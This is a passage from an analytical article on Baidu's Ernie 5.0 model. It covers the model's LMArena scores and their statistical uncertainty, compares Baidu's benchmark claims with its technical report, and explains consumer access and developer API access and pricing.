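| Preview-1103 | 9 December 2025 | Text | Unknown | Unknown |
| Preview-1203 | 22 December 2025 | Text | 1,451 | Disputed |
| Preview-1220 | 7 January 2026 | Vision | Unknown overall | Unknown overall |
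| 0110 | 14 January 2026 | Text | 1,460 ± 9 | Eighth |

In the vision ranking, users ask questions about pictures and the models answer in writing. No Ernie 5.0 build appears in both the text and vision rankings, which suggests that Baidu kept developing separate text and multimedia versions during the preview. Arena lists no vision entry for 0110, so the votes on the official release cover only its answers in the text ranking, although Baidu sold it as a model for four media.

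Pandaily's claim that 1203 came first worldwide is almost certainly wrong. In early November, Aigazine reported Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the lead with 1,452 points, one more than 1203 scored. By the time 1203 joined, LMArena had also added Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The build may have been first among Chinese models, or first in a category such as creative writing, which Pandaily also mentioned.

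The January result is better documented. 0110 ranked eighth overall and first among Chinese models, followed by Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7. It came second in mathematics, behind GPT-5.2 (High). The Decoder put 0110 level with OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1 (High) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A score of 1,460 would have led the ranking in early November. Ernie 5.0 improved over those ten weeks, but competitors released so many stronger models that it still fell in the ranking.

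### Two dates in January

The official build was out at least a week before Baidu formally launched it. Arena added it on 14 January under a name that no longer included "preview". The Decoder, citing Arena's 15 January ranking, described Ernie 5.0 as officially available, though only on the chatbot's website.

At the formal launch on 22 January, Baidu offered the official version through the app and Qianfan as well, as China Daily reported.

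Either date could therefore be considered the release date. If the suffix is a date, Baidu finalized the build on 10 January. LMArena users had voted on it thousands of times before the launch. At the launch, Baidu presented the finished build to the press and business customers, and there is no sign that it changed the model again in the days before.

### How LMArena turns votes into scores

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started LMArena as Chatbot Arena. By September 2025, its users had cast more than 3.5 million votes choosing between pairs of anonymous answers from over 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

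Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives every model one score and predicts the outcome of any pairing from the difference between two scores. If one model has score *A* and the other has score *B*, the probability that a user prefers the first is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

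LMArena's software calculates the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% probability of beating the other, and a model with a 400-point lead has a probability of about 91%.

The official release, 0110, is rated 1,460, and the first preview build is rated 1,432. With that 28-point gap, users should prefer 0110 about 54 times in 100, since 1/(1 + 10^(−28/400)) ≈ 0.54. Someone who tried both builds on a dozen questions would probably not notice the difference, and it would take about 600 votes to distinguish it reliably from an even split.

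### How certain the scores are

The figure after the ± sign is a 95% margin of error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. The 1022 build had a margin of 13 points on 2,132 votes, so 4,813 votes should give a margin of about 9. AI CERTs reported that margin for 0110 on 4,813 votes, so its figure is believable, even though the same article dates the ranking to 12 January, two days before LMArena added the build.

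Allowing for both margins of error, the gap between 1022 and 0110 could be about 12 to 44 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52% to 56%, so the improvement is probably real. The gap between 1203 and 0110 is 9 points, no more than the margin on 0110 alone, so the December preview may have been just as good as the official release.

These calculations also compare scores from different days. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a model's score can change when other models are added or when LMArena changes how it handles votes. On 13 January, one day before it added 0110, LMArena began filtering votes more consistently. It said this had barely changed the rankings, but that scores might shift more for models with fewer votes. It would be fairer to compare both builds' scores from the same day's table.

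The margins of error affect a model's rank as well as its score. The 1022 build tied for second, although Aigazine listed Claude and GPT models above it, with scores between 1,436 and 1,448. LMArena evidently treated models as tied when there weren't enough votes to tell which was better, which helps a new model with few votes and a wide margin. As more votes come in, the margin narrows and the model can drop several places even if its score stays the same. That may be why *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids*, published later in November, described the preview as trailing the leaders.

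Rankings in the smaller categories are even less certain. AITNT News (2026) reproduced a table for one category of image questions in which build 1220 came second, behind Gemini 3 Pro. Build 1220 scored 1,336 points, plus or minus 45, from only 176 votes. Its range of likely scores overlapped with those of the model above it and the five below it.

### Criticisms of the ranking

The most basic objection is that users vote for the answer they like, which isn't always the correct one. AI CERTs, citing research it calls WIMHF, wrote that voters can prefer long derivations to short proofs, and that politeness and refusals also affect their choices. In August 2025, LMArena said that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and that it would use the plain Bradley–Terry method for search while it studied them. This implies that it was already adjusting chat scores for style.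 Such an adjustment can reduce the advantage of long answers, but it doesn't help voters notice when a persuasive answer is wrong.

LMArena's voters choose their own questions, and neither the voters nor the questions are a random sample. LMArena has responded by publishing more specific rankings. In November 2025 it added eight for occupational fields, along with an "Expert" ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts. These are more relevant to, say, a lawyer or a software developer, but each is based on fewer votes and so has a wider margin of error.

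Votes are only useful if they are honest and the models stay anonymous. If a model mentions its developer in an answer, a fan of that company can vote for it. LMArena removes votes in which a model reveals its identity, and since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it found two more biases in a new type of comparison that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. The site now corrects for both biases.

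LMArena also lets developers test models anonymously before release. A company that tests several builds can publish the one with the highest score, which may be partly due to chance. If four equally good builds each had a margin of error of 9 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. That is much less than the 28-point gap between Ernie 5.0's first and last builds, but more than half the gap between the last two text builds.

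In September 2025, LMArena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that it had tested anonymously before their public release. The tag stays until a model has received enough fresh votes to remove the effect of a lucky test. The tag on the 1022 build therefore referred to how LMArena had collected the votes, though Aigazine had taken it as a sign that Baidu was still refining the model.

### What Baidu said had improved

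At the January launch, Baidu claimed breakthroughs in multimodal understanding, coding and creative writing. China Daily reported that Baidu's example of creative writing was a "Grand View Garden asset restructuring plan", a business document in the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel partly set in that garden.

Baidu also said that 835 experts had helped develop the model. They came from industries such as finance, healthcare and energy, and from academic subjects including mathematics, history and philosophy. According to Baidu, they contributed knowledge, judged the quality of the model's output and helped improve its logic, professional depth and values. Baidu didn't say how many of them had started work before November.

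None of these sources lists what changed between the preview and the official release. China Daily's account doesn't compare the two. The evaluation tables in the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* compare the finished model with its competitors and with its own base model, the version before the final stages of training, but not with the preview. Baidu told investors that January had brought "an updated version" but didn't explain what the update contained.

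Compared with the November list of strengths, the January list in China Daily adds coding and leaves out following instructions and using tools, the two strengths that the tool-calling fault had called into question. The difference may only reflect what one reporter chose to include, so it is weak evidence that the model changed.

MEXC's *Baidu (BIDU) Stock Soars as AI Model Claims Victory Over Google* (2026) reported that Baidu claimed Ernie 5.0 had better reasoning and comprehension than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the same competitors as in November. Investors responded very differently this time, and Baidu's shares rose by nearly 10% to a three-year high.

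### November's charts and February's tables

The technical report gives full results for many of the tests that VentureBeat named from Baidu's November charts, so readers can check Baidu's earlier claims against its later figures.

The tables list the model as "ERNIE 5.0", without a four-digit suffix. Based on the date, 0110 is the most likely build, but Baidu could have used a different one for some tests. Baidu ran the tests with its own evaluation software, ERNIE-Eval.

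In November, Baidu's strongest claim was that Ernie 5.0 beat GPT-5 (High) and Gemini 2.5 Pro at reading documents and charts. The February results support this for all three tests that VentureBeat named:

| Test | Ernie 5.0 | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | 87.80 | 78.24 | 84.08 | 89.44 |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) | 95.45 | 94.16 | 91.43 | 90.70 |
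| OCRBench (reading text in images, out of 1,000) | 878 | 804 | 866 | 909 |

Gemini 3 Pro, which joined LMArena five days after Baidu's conference, had taken the lead on two of the three. Ernie's advantage also disappeared on harder charts. On a test of reasoning about charts from scientific papers, listed in the tables as ChartXiv-RQ, it scored 67.10, compared with 81.10 for GPT-5 (High) and 81.40 for Gemini 3 Pro. These results are more encouraging for extracting figures from invoices than for analysing research papers.

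Across 22 tests of image and video understanding, Gemini 3 Pro came first in 19 and Ernie 5.0 in two. Ernie won DocVQA by a hundredth of a point over Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. It won much more clearly on VLMsAreBlind, which tests simple perception such as whether two lines cross, scoring 91.38 to Gemini 3 Pro's 80.83. Ernie was weaker on video, trailing GPT-5 (High) and both Gemini models on all three tests.

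The claims about generating pictures and video are harder to match. VentureBeat reported that Ernie 5.0 tied or beat Google's Veo 3 in an evaluation based on GenEval, in areas including semantic alignment (how well the result fits the request) and image quality. But Veo 3 generates video and GenEval tests still images, so the article may have combined two charts.

In February, Baidu compared Ernie with Veo 3 on VBench, a video test. Ernie scored higher on semantic alignment (83.40 to 82.49) but lower on quality (84.40 to 85.70) and overall. On GenEval it scored 90.1, between Alibaba's Qwen-Image (91.0) and Google's Nano Banana Pro (89.0). These are good results for a general model competing with specialised ones, but they don't support the November claim about quality.

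Baidu also gave scores for two audio tests on which, in November, it had said only that its results were competitive. On MMAU, a broad test of understanding sounds, speech and music, Ernie scored 80.40, just behind Gemini 3 Pro's 80.80. On TUT2017, which tests whether a model can recognise places from background noise, Ernie came first with 68.09.

Ernie 5.0 was also very accurate at transcribing clearly read speech. On AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings, its error rate was 0.31%, half that of the next-best model. On the more varied recordings of WenetSpeech, it made more mistakes than three of its five competitors. Its error rate on the internet audio in that set was 7.27%, compared with 4.69% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni.

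Ernie 5.0 did less well in spoken conversation. On CommonEval, a set of spoken questions, it scored 3.74, down from 4.39 for its base model and the lowest of the six finished models in the table. On another set, SD-QA, the score fell from 86.44 for the base model to 77.58 for the finished one. The later training evidently made Ernie worse at some spoken tasks, and Baidu doesn't discuss the drop in its commentary on the results.

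### Did it match GPT-5?

In the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, Baidu writes that on general reasoning, mathematics and coding, Ernie 5.0 "consistently matches or outperforms" DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (High) on most tests. It concedes that Gemini 3 Pro leads on several of the hardest ones. The table of language results has ten rows in these areas:

| Test | Ernie 5.0 | GPT-5 (High) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
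|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 83.80 | 87.10 | 85.00 | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.81 | 24.80 | 25.10 | 21.60 | 37.50 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 86.36 | 85.70 | 82.40 | 86.40 | 91.90 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 89.06 | 94.60 | 93.10 | 88.00 | 95.00 |
| HMMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 79.58 | 93.30 | 86.67 | 81.20 | 93.33 |
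| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 76.21 | 81.70 | 81.06 | 72.90 | 86.34 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 94.48 | 92.70 | 90.80 | 94.50 | 95.12 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 82.54 | 83.10 | 81.48 | 73.80 | 86.21 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 96.50 | 98.80 | 97.60 | 92.90 | 95.50 |
| BBEH (varied reasoning) | 66.63 | 69.00 | 67.04 | 68.80 | 78.80 |

Ernie trails GPT-5 (High) on seven of the ten tests and DeepSeek's model on six. It beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on five and trails it on the other five, two of them by less than 0.05 points. If differences of less than one point count as matches, Ernie matches or beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven tests, DeepSeek's model on five and GPT-5 (High) on four. Baidu's claim therefore holds for only one of the three competitors it names, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

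The claim would be true of the whole language table. Ernie beats GPT-5 (High) on 12 of its 21 rows because it does much better on factual knowledge, following instructions and tool use. It beats even Gemini 3 Pro on nine rows.

Factual recall is Ernie's clearest strength. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each, it scored 74.01. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.33, GPT-5 (High) 51.30 and DeepSeek's model 28.02. A very large network has more room to store facts, which may partly explain Ernie's high score.

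Baidu also says that the later stages of training improved on the base model's already strong factual results. But on ChineseSimpleQA, the only factual test in both tables, the finished model scored 86.03, lower than the base model's 90.09. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the base model saw ten worked examples before each question, but they don't support Baidu's statement.

Ernie 5.0 also led on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and details over a long conversation. It scored 65.98, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 62.50 and GPT-5 (High) with 58.30. It led Gemini 3 Pro by more than four points on Multi-IF, which tests whether a model follows instructions over several turns and in several languages. Neither test involves tool use, so the results don't show whether Baidu fixed the tool-calling fault.

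Ernie's results were mixed on agent tasks, in which a model carries out several steps or uses software. It came first on both the English and Chinese versions of ACEBench, a test of tool use. On SpreadSheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, it scored 40.08, below Gemini 3 Pro's 55.36 but above the other three.

Baidu's choice of competitors makes Ernie 5.0 look better in all these comparisons. Baidu added Gemini 3 Pro but kept GPT-5 as OpenAI's entry, although GPT-5.1 had been on LMArena since November and GPT-5.2 since December. It left out Anthropic's Claude models. Its figures therefore can't show how Ernie 5.0 compared with the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic in early 2026.

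### Second in one maths ranking, last in another

LMArena ranked 0110 second at mathematics, but in Baidu's own table, Ernie 5.0 came last of five models on HMMT 2025, a set of problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. If Baidu used the usual 30 problems, Ernie 5.0 solved about 24 on average, while GPT-5 (High) and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 28.

Part of the explanation is that LMArena had very few votes on mathematics. AI CERTs reported a score of 1,487 based on 315 votes, with a margin of error of 32 points, so the true score could have been anywhere between 1,455 and 1,519. Second place may have been mostly luck.

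The questions also differ. HMMT consists of difficult contest problems with definite answers, and a model gets no credit for explaining a wrong answer well. LMArena's category contains whatever mathematics its users ask about. The leading models can probably all solve much of it, in which case people will vote for the clearer explanation. On a difficult problem, many voters can't tell which answer is right.

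A model can be much weaker on hard problems and still do well in such a ranking. Suppose 5.5% of the mathematics questions are very hard, which is the share of all prompts that LMArena's Expert ranking uses, and Ernie wins only 30% of the votes against a competitor on those questions but 53% on the rest. Its overall share would be 0.055 × 30% + 0.945 × 53%, or about 51.7%. LMArena's formula would put it about 12 points ahead of that competitor, even though it lost badly on the questions most like those in HMMT.

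The two results may also come from different builds, since Baidu didn't identify the one in its table, but the small number of votes and the difference in questions are enough to explain the gap. For homework or everyday calculations, LMArena's result may be the more useful guide, though its margin of error is wide. HMMT is more relevant to research or contest mathematics, where Ernie 5.0 was clearly behind. Baidu acknowledges "a moderate gap" to models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the most challenging reasoning tests, which understates a difference of almost 14 points.

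### An outside test

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, ranked the preview much lower than LMArena's users did. Design for Online's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* (2026), a listing that draws on those results, places the model 105th out of 365, with a score of 29.1 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index.

The preview ranks lower than it would have in November, because the listing dates from May 2026 and includes models released in the six months between. The listing is also a second-hand source with at least one obvious mistake, since it gives the model's price as zero but describes the model as one of the most expensive on the market.

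The score is for the Thinking Preview of 13 November, so it can't show whether the official release was better. For 0110, LMArena votes are still the main evidence from outside Baidu.

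## How could ordinary users get Ernie 5.0?

From 22 January 2026, people could use the official version of Ernie 5.0 in the Ernie app and on the chatbot's website, apparently for free. The app worked with text, images, audio and video, but Baidu didn't say how much of this Ernie 5.0 did itself. The 200 million monthly users cited in news reports at the time were users of Baidu's AI assistant, which is built into its search app, and it is unknown how many of them used Ernie 5.0.

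### The app and the website

Zheng reported that individuals could get the new version through the official app and website. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, named them as the Wenxin app and the Yiyan website. The Decoder gave the website's address as ernie.baidu.com.

Besides the phone app, Baidu had versions for Windows and macOS. The iPhone version was a 372-megabyte download and needed only iOS 13, released in 2019. An old phone was enough because the model ran on Baidu's servers.

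Baidu had separate sites for Wenxin Yiyan, Wenxin and Wenxin Assistant until it merged them on 25 June 2026, according to the Chinese technology writer 懂懂 (2026) in *百度文心多站合一，AI进入"统一入口"时代*. In January, DoNews mentioned only the Yiyan site, so it is unclear whether users could also select Ernie 5.0 on the other two.

### What it cost

There is no sign that Baidu charged individuals for Ernie 5.0. China Daily (2025) reported that Baidu had made the chatbot free in March 2025. In June 2026, the Chinese technology column 新立场 (2026) reported in *文心升级、豆包收费，AI告别“唯流量论”* that the service was still free. That same week, ByteDance introduced paid plans for its rival chatbot, Doubao, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month.

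When Baidu first announced the free service, it said lower inference costs had made it possible (Fortune, 2025). But chatbots have since taken on more expensive work. *原生AI入口分流* (字母榜, 2026) cited a Stanford working paper which found that AI agents writing code could use 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. It is unclear whether Baidu limited free use of Ernie 5.0.

On the app's App Store page, Baidu lists in-app purchases of "energy value" (能量值) in amounts from 1 to 500 yuan, but it doesn't explain what the energy is for. Apps often sell such credits for jobs that take a lot of computation, such as making videos. Nothing on the page suggests that users needed the credits to chat with Ernie 5.0.

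### Accounts, languages and users abroad

The account rules for January 2026 are poorly documented. When the iPhone app came out in 2023, users needed a Baidu account, according to the Taiwanese article *「文心一言」App 正式登上 App Store,比 ChatGPT 更懂你(各種意義?)*. Its writer downloaded the app but couldn't log in with an old Baidu account.

Baidu states on the later App Store page that it may collect contact information and link it to a user's identity. This is consistent with an account system, but it doesn't show that everyone had to register or needed a Chinese phone number. The assistant inside the search app was easier to reach. Cheng reported that people could switch to it from an ordinary search with one tap, without registering.

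In 2023 only the mainland Chinese App Store carried the app, but Baidu later listed it abroad. One copy of its App Store page shows prices in Egyptian pounds, and Baidu also had a page in Denmark's store. The Egyptian page had too few ratings for Apple to show an average, so the app probably had few users there. A listing doesn't guarantee that people in that country can create an account.

The website was probably open to at least some people outside China, since a reporter for the American outlet VentureBeat had used it during the preview.

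Apple's page lists English as the app's only language, which is hard to believe because Baidu wrote the description and the names of the in-app purchases in Chinese, and advertises the app for writing in Chinese. The English entry may be a default that nobody changed. It is also unclear whether the website had an English menu. The menu language matters less for conversation, because Ernie 5.0 can read and write English either way.

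### Choosing Ernie 5.0

Users had to check which model they were using. In November, Ernie 5.0 was an option in a menu on the website. In its App Store description, Baidu told users they could "freely switch" to the 5.0 Preview in the app. Neither source shows which model answered people who never opened the menu.

It is also unclear whether Baidu automatically moved preview users to the official version. Baidu offered both in the same places, so the simplest approach would have been to replace the preview with the official version under the same menu entry. But a June 2026 copy of the App Store page still listed the 5.0 Preview as Baidu's latest model, five months after the official release.

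Baidu probably edited that page around the time of the official release but left the outdated word "Preview" in place. The page also advertises a group chat feature that was still in testing, and GMT8 Press (2026) reported on 16 January that Baidu would gradually open that test in late January. The page is therefore poor evidence of which build the app used, especially as both Zheng and DoNews reported that the official version was available in the app.

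Asking the chatbot wouldn't have settled the question, because language models often give the wrong name or version when asked what they are.

### What the app could do

According to Baidu's App Store page, the app covered all four media that Baidu claimed for Ernie 5.0, as both input and output. The table shows the features listed there.

| Medium | What users could put in | What they could get back |
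|---|---|---|
| Text | Typed questions and documents, including files from WeChat conversations | Answers, reports, speeches, lesson plans, fiction and slide presentations |
| Images | Photos to ask questions about | New pictures, retouched photos and comic strips |
| Audio | Spoken questions, including in Cantonese and regional dialects | Spoken replies in video calls, including in dialect |
| Video | Video questions and live video calls | Videos made from a sentence, and animated pictures |

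These are features of the app, though, and a chatbot can use a different model for each one. Baidu doesn't say which models it uses for them. On that page, it credits the 5.0 Preview only with strengths in creative writing and following difficult instructions, both of which involve text.

**Text** was the output users could most confidently attribute to Ernie 5.0, provided they had selected it. Even so, other software handled parts of some text tasks. To make a presentation, for example, a user gave the app a topic, a length and an audience. A language model can write the outline and wording, but a separate program normally turns them into a slide file.

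It is less certain that the app used Ernie 5.0 for **images**. The model could answer questions about photos and did well in Baidu's tests of reading documents and charts, so Baidu had good reason to use it for those tasks. It could also generate pictures, which a second model sharpened. But Baidu could just as easily have sent requests for comics or retouched photos to a specialised image model, which would probably have been cheaper to run.

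Users would have found it especially hard to tell how the app processed audio. An omni-modal model can process a recording directly, including the speaker's tone and any background noise. The older method uses one program to transcribe the speech, a language model to answer in text, and another program to read the answer aloud, so the language model never receives the sound. Either method lets a person talk to the app in Cantonese, and Baidu didn't say which one the app used.

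**Video** input and output raise the same question. During a live call, an app can send a model continuous video or only occasional still pictures, which take far less computation. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes how the model generates clips, but it doesn't show that the app's one-sentence video feature used that ability.

Users who wanted to try the four-media model Baidu had advertised therefore couldn't be sure they had. They could learn little about Ernie 5.0 from the quality of the app's pictures.

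The newer group chat feature let several people share a conversation with several AI characters, which were meant to follow the discussion and join in at suitable moments. GMT8 Press described uses such as brainstorming at work and organising family life. Baidu's App Store page also listed role-playing, riddles, health reminders and trip planning. It is unclear which model ran the characters.

### The 200 million monthly users

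The figure first appeared on 20 January, two days before the launch. According to Hwang, the Wall Street Journal reported that day, citing people familiar with internal matters, that Ernie Assistant had passed 200 million monthly users. On launch day, 1001rss' *Baidu launches Ernie 5.0* mentioned the new model and the 200 million users in the same sentence, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the number of people using Ernie 5.0.

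Baidu confirmed the number in February, reporting 202 million for December, and noted that such figures came from unaudited internal records.

People open Ernie Assistant with a button in the middle of the search app's bottom row. Hwang reported that the PC version has the assistant too. The assistant can also connect to other companies' services, including Meituan, JD.com and Trip.com, so that users can order food or book a flight.

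Reporters often used the names of the assistant and the chatbot interchangeably. Cheng attributed the same Wall Street Journal figure to "Ernie Bot", normally the name of the separate chatbot. The two products overlapped, but Baidu gave them separate websites until June 2026. Baidu hasn't said whether the 202 million includes people who used only the Ernie app.

Baidu's presentation of the figure suggests that it was mainly about search. In its results, Baidu discusses Ernie Assistant alongside the search app in the section on AI marketing, rather than in the section on AI applications, which covers products such as its coding platform Miaoda. KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth* puts the assistant's users at roughly 30% of the search app's. If nearly all of them came from the search app, about 70% of the people who opened it that month didn't use the assistant.

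There are three reasons not to treat the 202 million as users of Ernie 5.0:

- **The date:** Baidu counted them in December, when Ernie 5.0 was still a preview.
- **The choice of models:** Hwang reported that the assistant's users could choose between several models, including ones from DeepSeek. Some of the 202 million may not have used any Ernie model.
- **The cost:** Cheng reported that Baidu had a separate team for models in its products, which focused on smaller models, fast responses and low costs. A very large model would be an expensive default for quick questions in a search app.

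Cheng also wrote that Ernie 5.0 provided the abilities Ernie Bot used to serve Baidu's users, so the new model may have handled some of the assistant's traffic after January. Cheng didn't say how much in the article, and Baidu hasn't published a figure.

The number is also hard to compare with others. Fortune had reported that Ernie Bot had about 430 million users in November 2024, more than twice Baidu's later figure of 202 million. The older number was for the chatbot's whole "user base", which may include everyone who had ever signed up. Baidu's figure covers a single month and may include people who tapped the button only once, so the gap doesn't mean that Baidu lost half its users.

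By comparison, China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, according to official statistics cited by 字母榜. If the two counts used similar definitions, about a third of those people used Baidu's assistant that month. ByteDance's Doubao was probably used more often, since Cheng reported that it had passed 100 million daily users by the end of the year.

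## How did developers get Ernie 5.0, and what did it cost?

Developers reached Ernie 5.0 through Qianfan, first as a preview in November 2025 and then as the official version from 22 January 2026. Baidu charged ¥6 per million input tokens and ¥24 per million output tokens. Requests with more than about 32,000 input tokens apparently cost ¥10 and ¥40 per million. The official release doesn't seem to have changed these prices. The lower rates are well supported, but the higher ones come from resellers and price-tracking sites, which sometimes make mistakes.

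### Was the official version on Qianfan in January?

Two January reports seem to contradict each other. The Decoder wrote that "for now" people could use the model only on the chatbot's website, while Zheng reported that companies and developers could use it through Qianfan.

The Decoder's statement can't be true of every build, because Qianfan had offered a preview since November. It fits ERNIE-5.0-0110 in the week before the formal launch. The Decoder relied on a post by Baidu on X and a ranking dated 15 January. Zheng's report is the better guide to what developers could use from the launch onward, because it was written that day, 22 January.

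Artificial Analysis lists the Thinking Preview as having "No publicly available API". But the reseller WCode, in *Baidu ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview API 接口、模型参数 & 代码示例*, shows a sample answer from that model with a timestamp of 3 February 2026, so the preview was still responding to API requests twelve days after the official release. Artificial Analysis may have updated its page after the preview closed, or may never have had access itself. Design for Online, which draws on the same data, lists the price as zero, possibly because the data had no price.

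### From account to first answer

Baidu's *Quick Start*, a guide for Qianfan's international customers updated in April 2026, describes a short process:

1. **Account:** The developer logs in to Baidu AI Cloud. OpenClaw's *Qianfan*, a setup page for software that runs AI agents, adds that new customers have to enable access to the Qianfan API.
2. **Key:** In the security section of the console, the developer creates an API key, a long password that identifies the customer to Baidu. The developer also selects which Baidu services the key may use.
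3. **Model name:** The developer picks a name from Qianfan's model list. Baidu's own examples use much older models, so anyone copying them has to replace the name to get Ernie 5.0.
4. **Request:** The developer's program sends the key, the model name and the messages to Qianfan, which returns the answer as structured text.

The messages can include a system prompt as well as the user's question. To continue a conversation, a program normally resends the earlier messages each time, and the customer pays for them again as input.

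Qianfan accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, so a company with software written for OpenAI's models can often switch to Ernie 5.0 by changing the server address, API key and model name. It may still need to rewrite prompts that worked well with the previous model.

Older instructions are more complicated. *零基础调用文心大模型4.5API实操手册* (2025), Baidu's beginner's guide to Ernie 4.5, also has the developer create an "application", receive two keys and exchange them for a temporary access token that the program must keep renewing. (This token is a pass, unrelated to the tokens that models process.) The newer guide replaces these steps with a single key.

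The international guide and OpenClaw also give different server addresses for Qianfan. A developer whose key fails should check that the key and the address are for the same version of the service.

According to Baidu's *LLM API*, Baidu also offers Ernie models through AI Studio, which runs on Qianfan and accepts the same request format. It is unclear whether Ernie 5.0 was among them.

### Which name gave the official build?

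Baidu and its resellers used three names for Ernie 5.0, none of which contains a build number. No listing connects these names to 0110, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Model name | First known listing | Likely build after 22 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ernie-5.0-thinking-preview | Baidu's model list, 12 November 2025 | A preview build, unless Baidu redirected the name |
| ernie-5.0-thinking-latest | Baidu's model list, 12 November 2025 | 0110 |
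| ernie-5.0 | Listings made after the official release | 0110 |

The plain name, "ernie-5.0", is the strongest candidate. Toolnavs found only the two longer names in November, so Baidu probably added the plain one later. Arena also dropped "preview" from the name when it listed 0110. By June 2026, LLM Reference gave "ernie-5.0" as the model's main name and described the preview name as its thinking mode.

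The "latest" name must have first pointed to a preview build, since 0110 didn't exist yet. The reseller 302.AI, in *ernie-5.0-thinking-latest* (2025), described the preview in its text about "latest", and it charged the same for both names. If Baidu followed the usual convention, it moved "latest" to 0110 in January, and programs using that name switched models without notice. That would have suited customers who wanted automatic improvements, but it would have been less welcome to a company that had carefully tested its prompts on the preview.

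Developers couldn't easily check which build they had. In WCode's sample, the response repeats the model name from the request but gives no build number, and the model's answer identifies it only as Wenxin Yiyan, or ERNIE Bot, without a version. Baidu could replace the model behind any of the three names, so it is sensible to rerun the same test questions from time to time.

### Limits on length and speed

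The context window is 128,000 tokens. LLM Reference lists a maximum output of 65,536 tokens, close to the 64,000 that DeepLearning.AI reported for the preview.

The prompt and the answer probably have to share the 128,000-token window, because the network processes them as one sequence. WCode's general rule for the models it sells is also that an answer can be as long as the window minus the prompt. Under that rule, a developer who wanted the longest possible answer could send only about 62,000 tokens. However, DeepLearning.AI lists the 128,000 tokens as a limit on input, which could mean that the input and output limits are separate.

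The *ERNIE 5.0* entry on ModelCompare, another tracking site, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 January 2025, which may be a placeholder because it is the first of the year. If the date is right, the model's knowledge was already a year out of date at its official release, and developers would have to supply newer facts in the prompt or through a search tool.

API providers also limit how fast customers can send requests, usually by capping requests and tokens per minute. LLM Reference's *Baidu Qianfan Models* notes that Qianfan documents its rate limits, but none of the listings gives the figures for Ernie 5.0, which anyone planning a busy service would need. The limits may also depend on the customer's account, so a developer would have to check them in the Qianfan console.

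### Tools

ModelCompare and LLM Reference both list tool use for Ernie 5.0, and Baidu's Qianfan documentation has a page on tool use under the name "function calling". The developer describes the available functions in the request, such as one that looks up an order. To use one, the model returns the function's name and inputs. The developer's program runs the function and sends back the result, and the model then writes its answer.

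Developers have more control than users of the chatbot had, because the model can't run anything on the customer's computers by itself. They can leave tools out of a request. WCode also documents a setting that forbids tool calls, but warns that some settings work only with certain models. Either method might have limited the preview's tool-calling fault, but no one has reported testing this on Qianfan.

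Qianfan's documentation also covers structured output, which makes a model answer in a fixed format that a program can read. LLM Reference lists Ernie 5.0 as supporting it, while ModelCompare lists support as unknown.

### Text out only

Baidu marketed Ernie 5.0 as a model that could produce text, images, audio and video, but developers on Qianfan could probably get only text output. ModelCompare lists text, images and video as inputs and text as the only output. *Ernie 5.0*, a documentation page from the reseller AI/ML API, describes text generation, visual understanding and reasoning.

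Baidu's international documentation and the price listings are also consistent with this. The documentation has sections on generating text, on reasoning, and on understanding images and video, but none on generating pictures or speech. None of the listings has a charge per picture or per second of video.

Some sources describe a wider range of outputs. DeepLearning.AI includes images, audio and video, and so does AI/ML API's sales page, although AI/ML API's own documentation lists fewer. These descriptions are accurate for the model Baidu built, but they don't show that developers could generate images with Ernie 5.0 through Qianfan.

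Ernie 5.0's support for audio input is less clear. LLM Reference lists audio among the model's capabilities, but ModelCompare doesn't list it as an input. Developers who wanted the model to process recordings would have needed to test this first or transcribe them with other software.

### Why the listed prices differ

When Baidu launched the preview, VentureBeat reported that Qianfan charged ¥0.006 per thousand input tokens and ¥0.024 per thousand output tokens. That is ¥6 and ¥24 per million, which VentureBeat converted to $0.85 and $3.40. Later listings give several other dollar prices, including $1.40 and $5.60 in AnotherWrapper's *ERNIE 5.0 Pricing*, a tracking page from August 2026. The price seems to have changed several times.

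Two yuan prices explain nearly all of them. WCode and 302.AI both divide requests into two tiers, one for inputs of up to 32K tokens and one for longer inputs. WCode charges ¥6.25 and ¥25 in the lower tier and ¥10.50 and ¥40 in the upper one. If Baidu's own upper tier is ¥10 and ¥40, each dollar price corresponds to a plausible exchange rate:

| Listing | Date | Input / output per million tokens | Matching yuan price | Yuan per dollar |
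|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | November 2025 | $0.85 / $3.40 | ¥6 / ¥24 | 7.06 |
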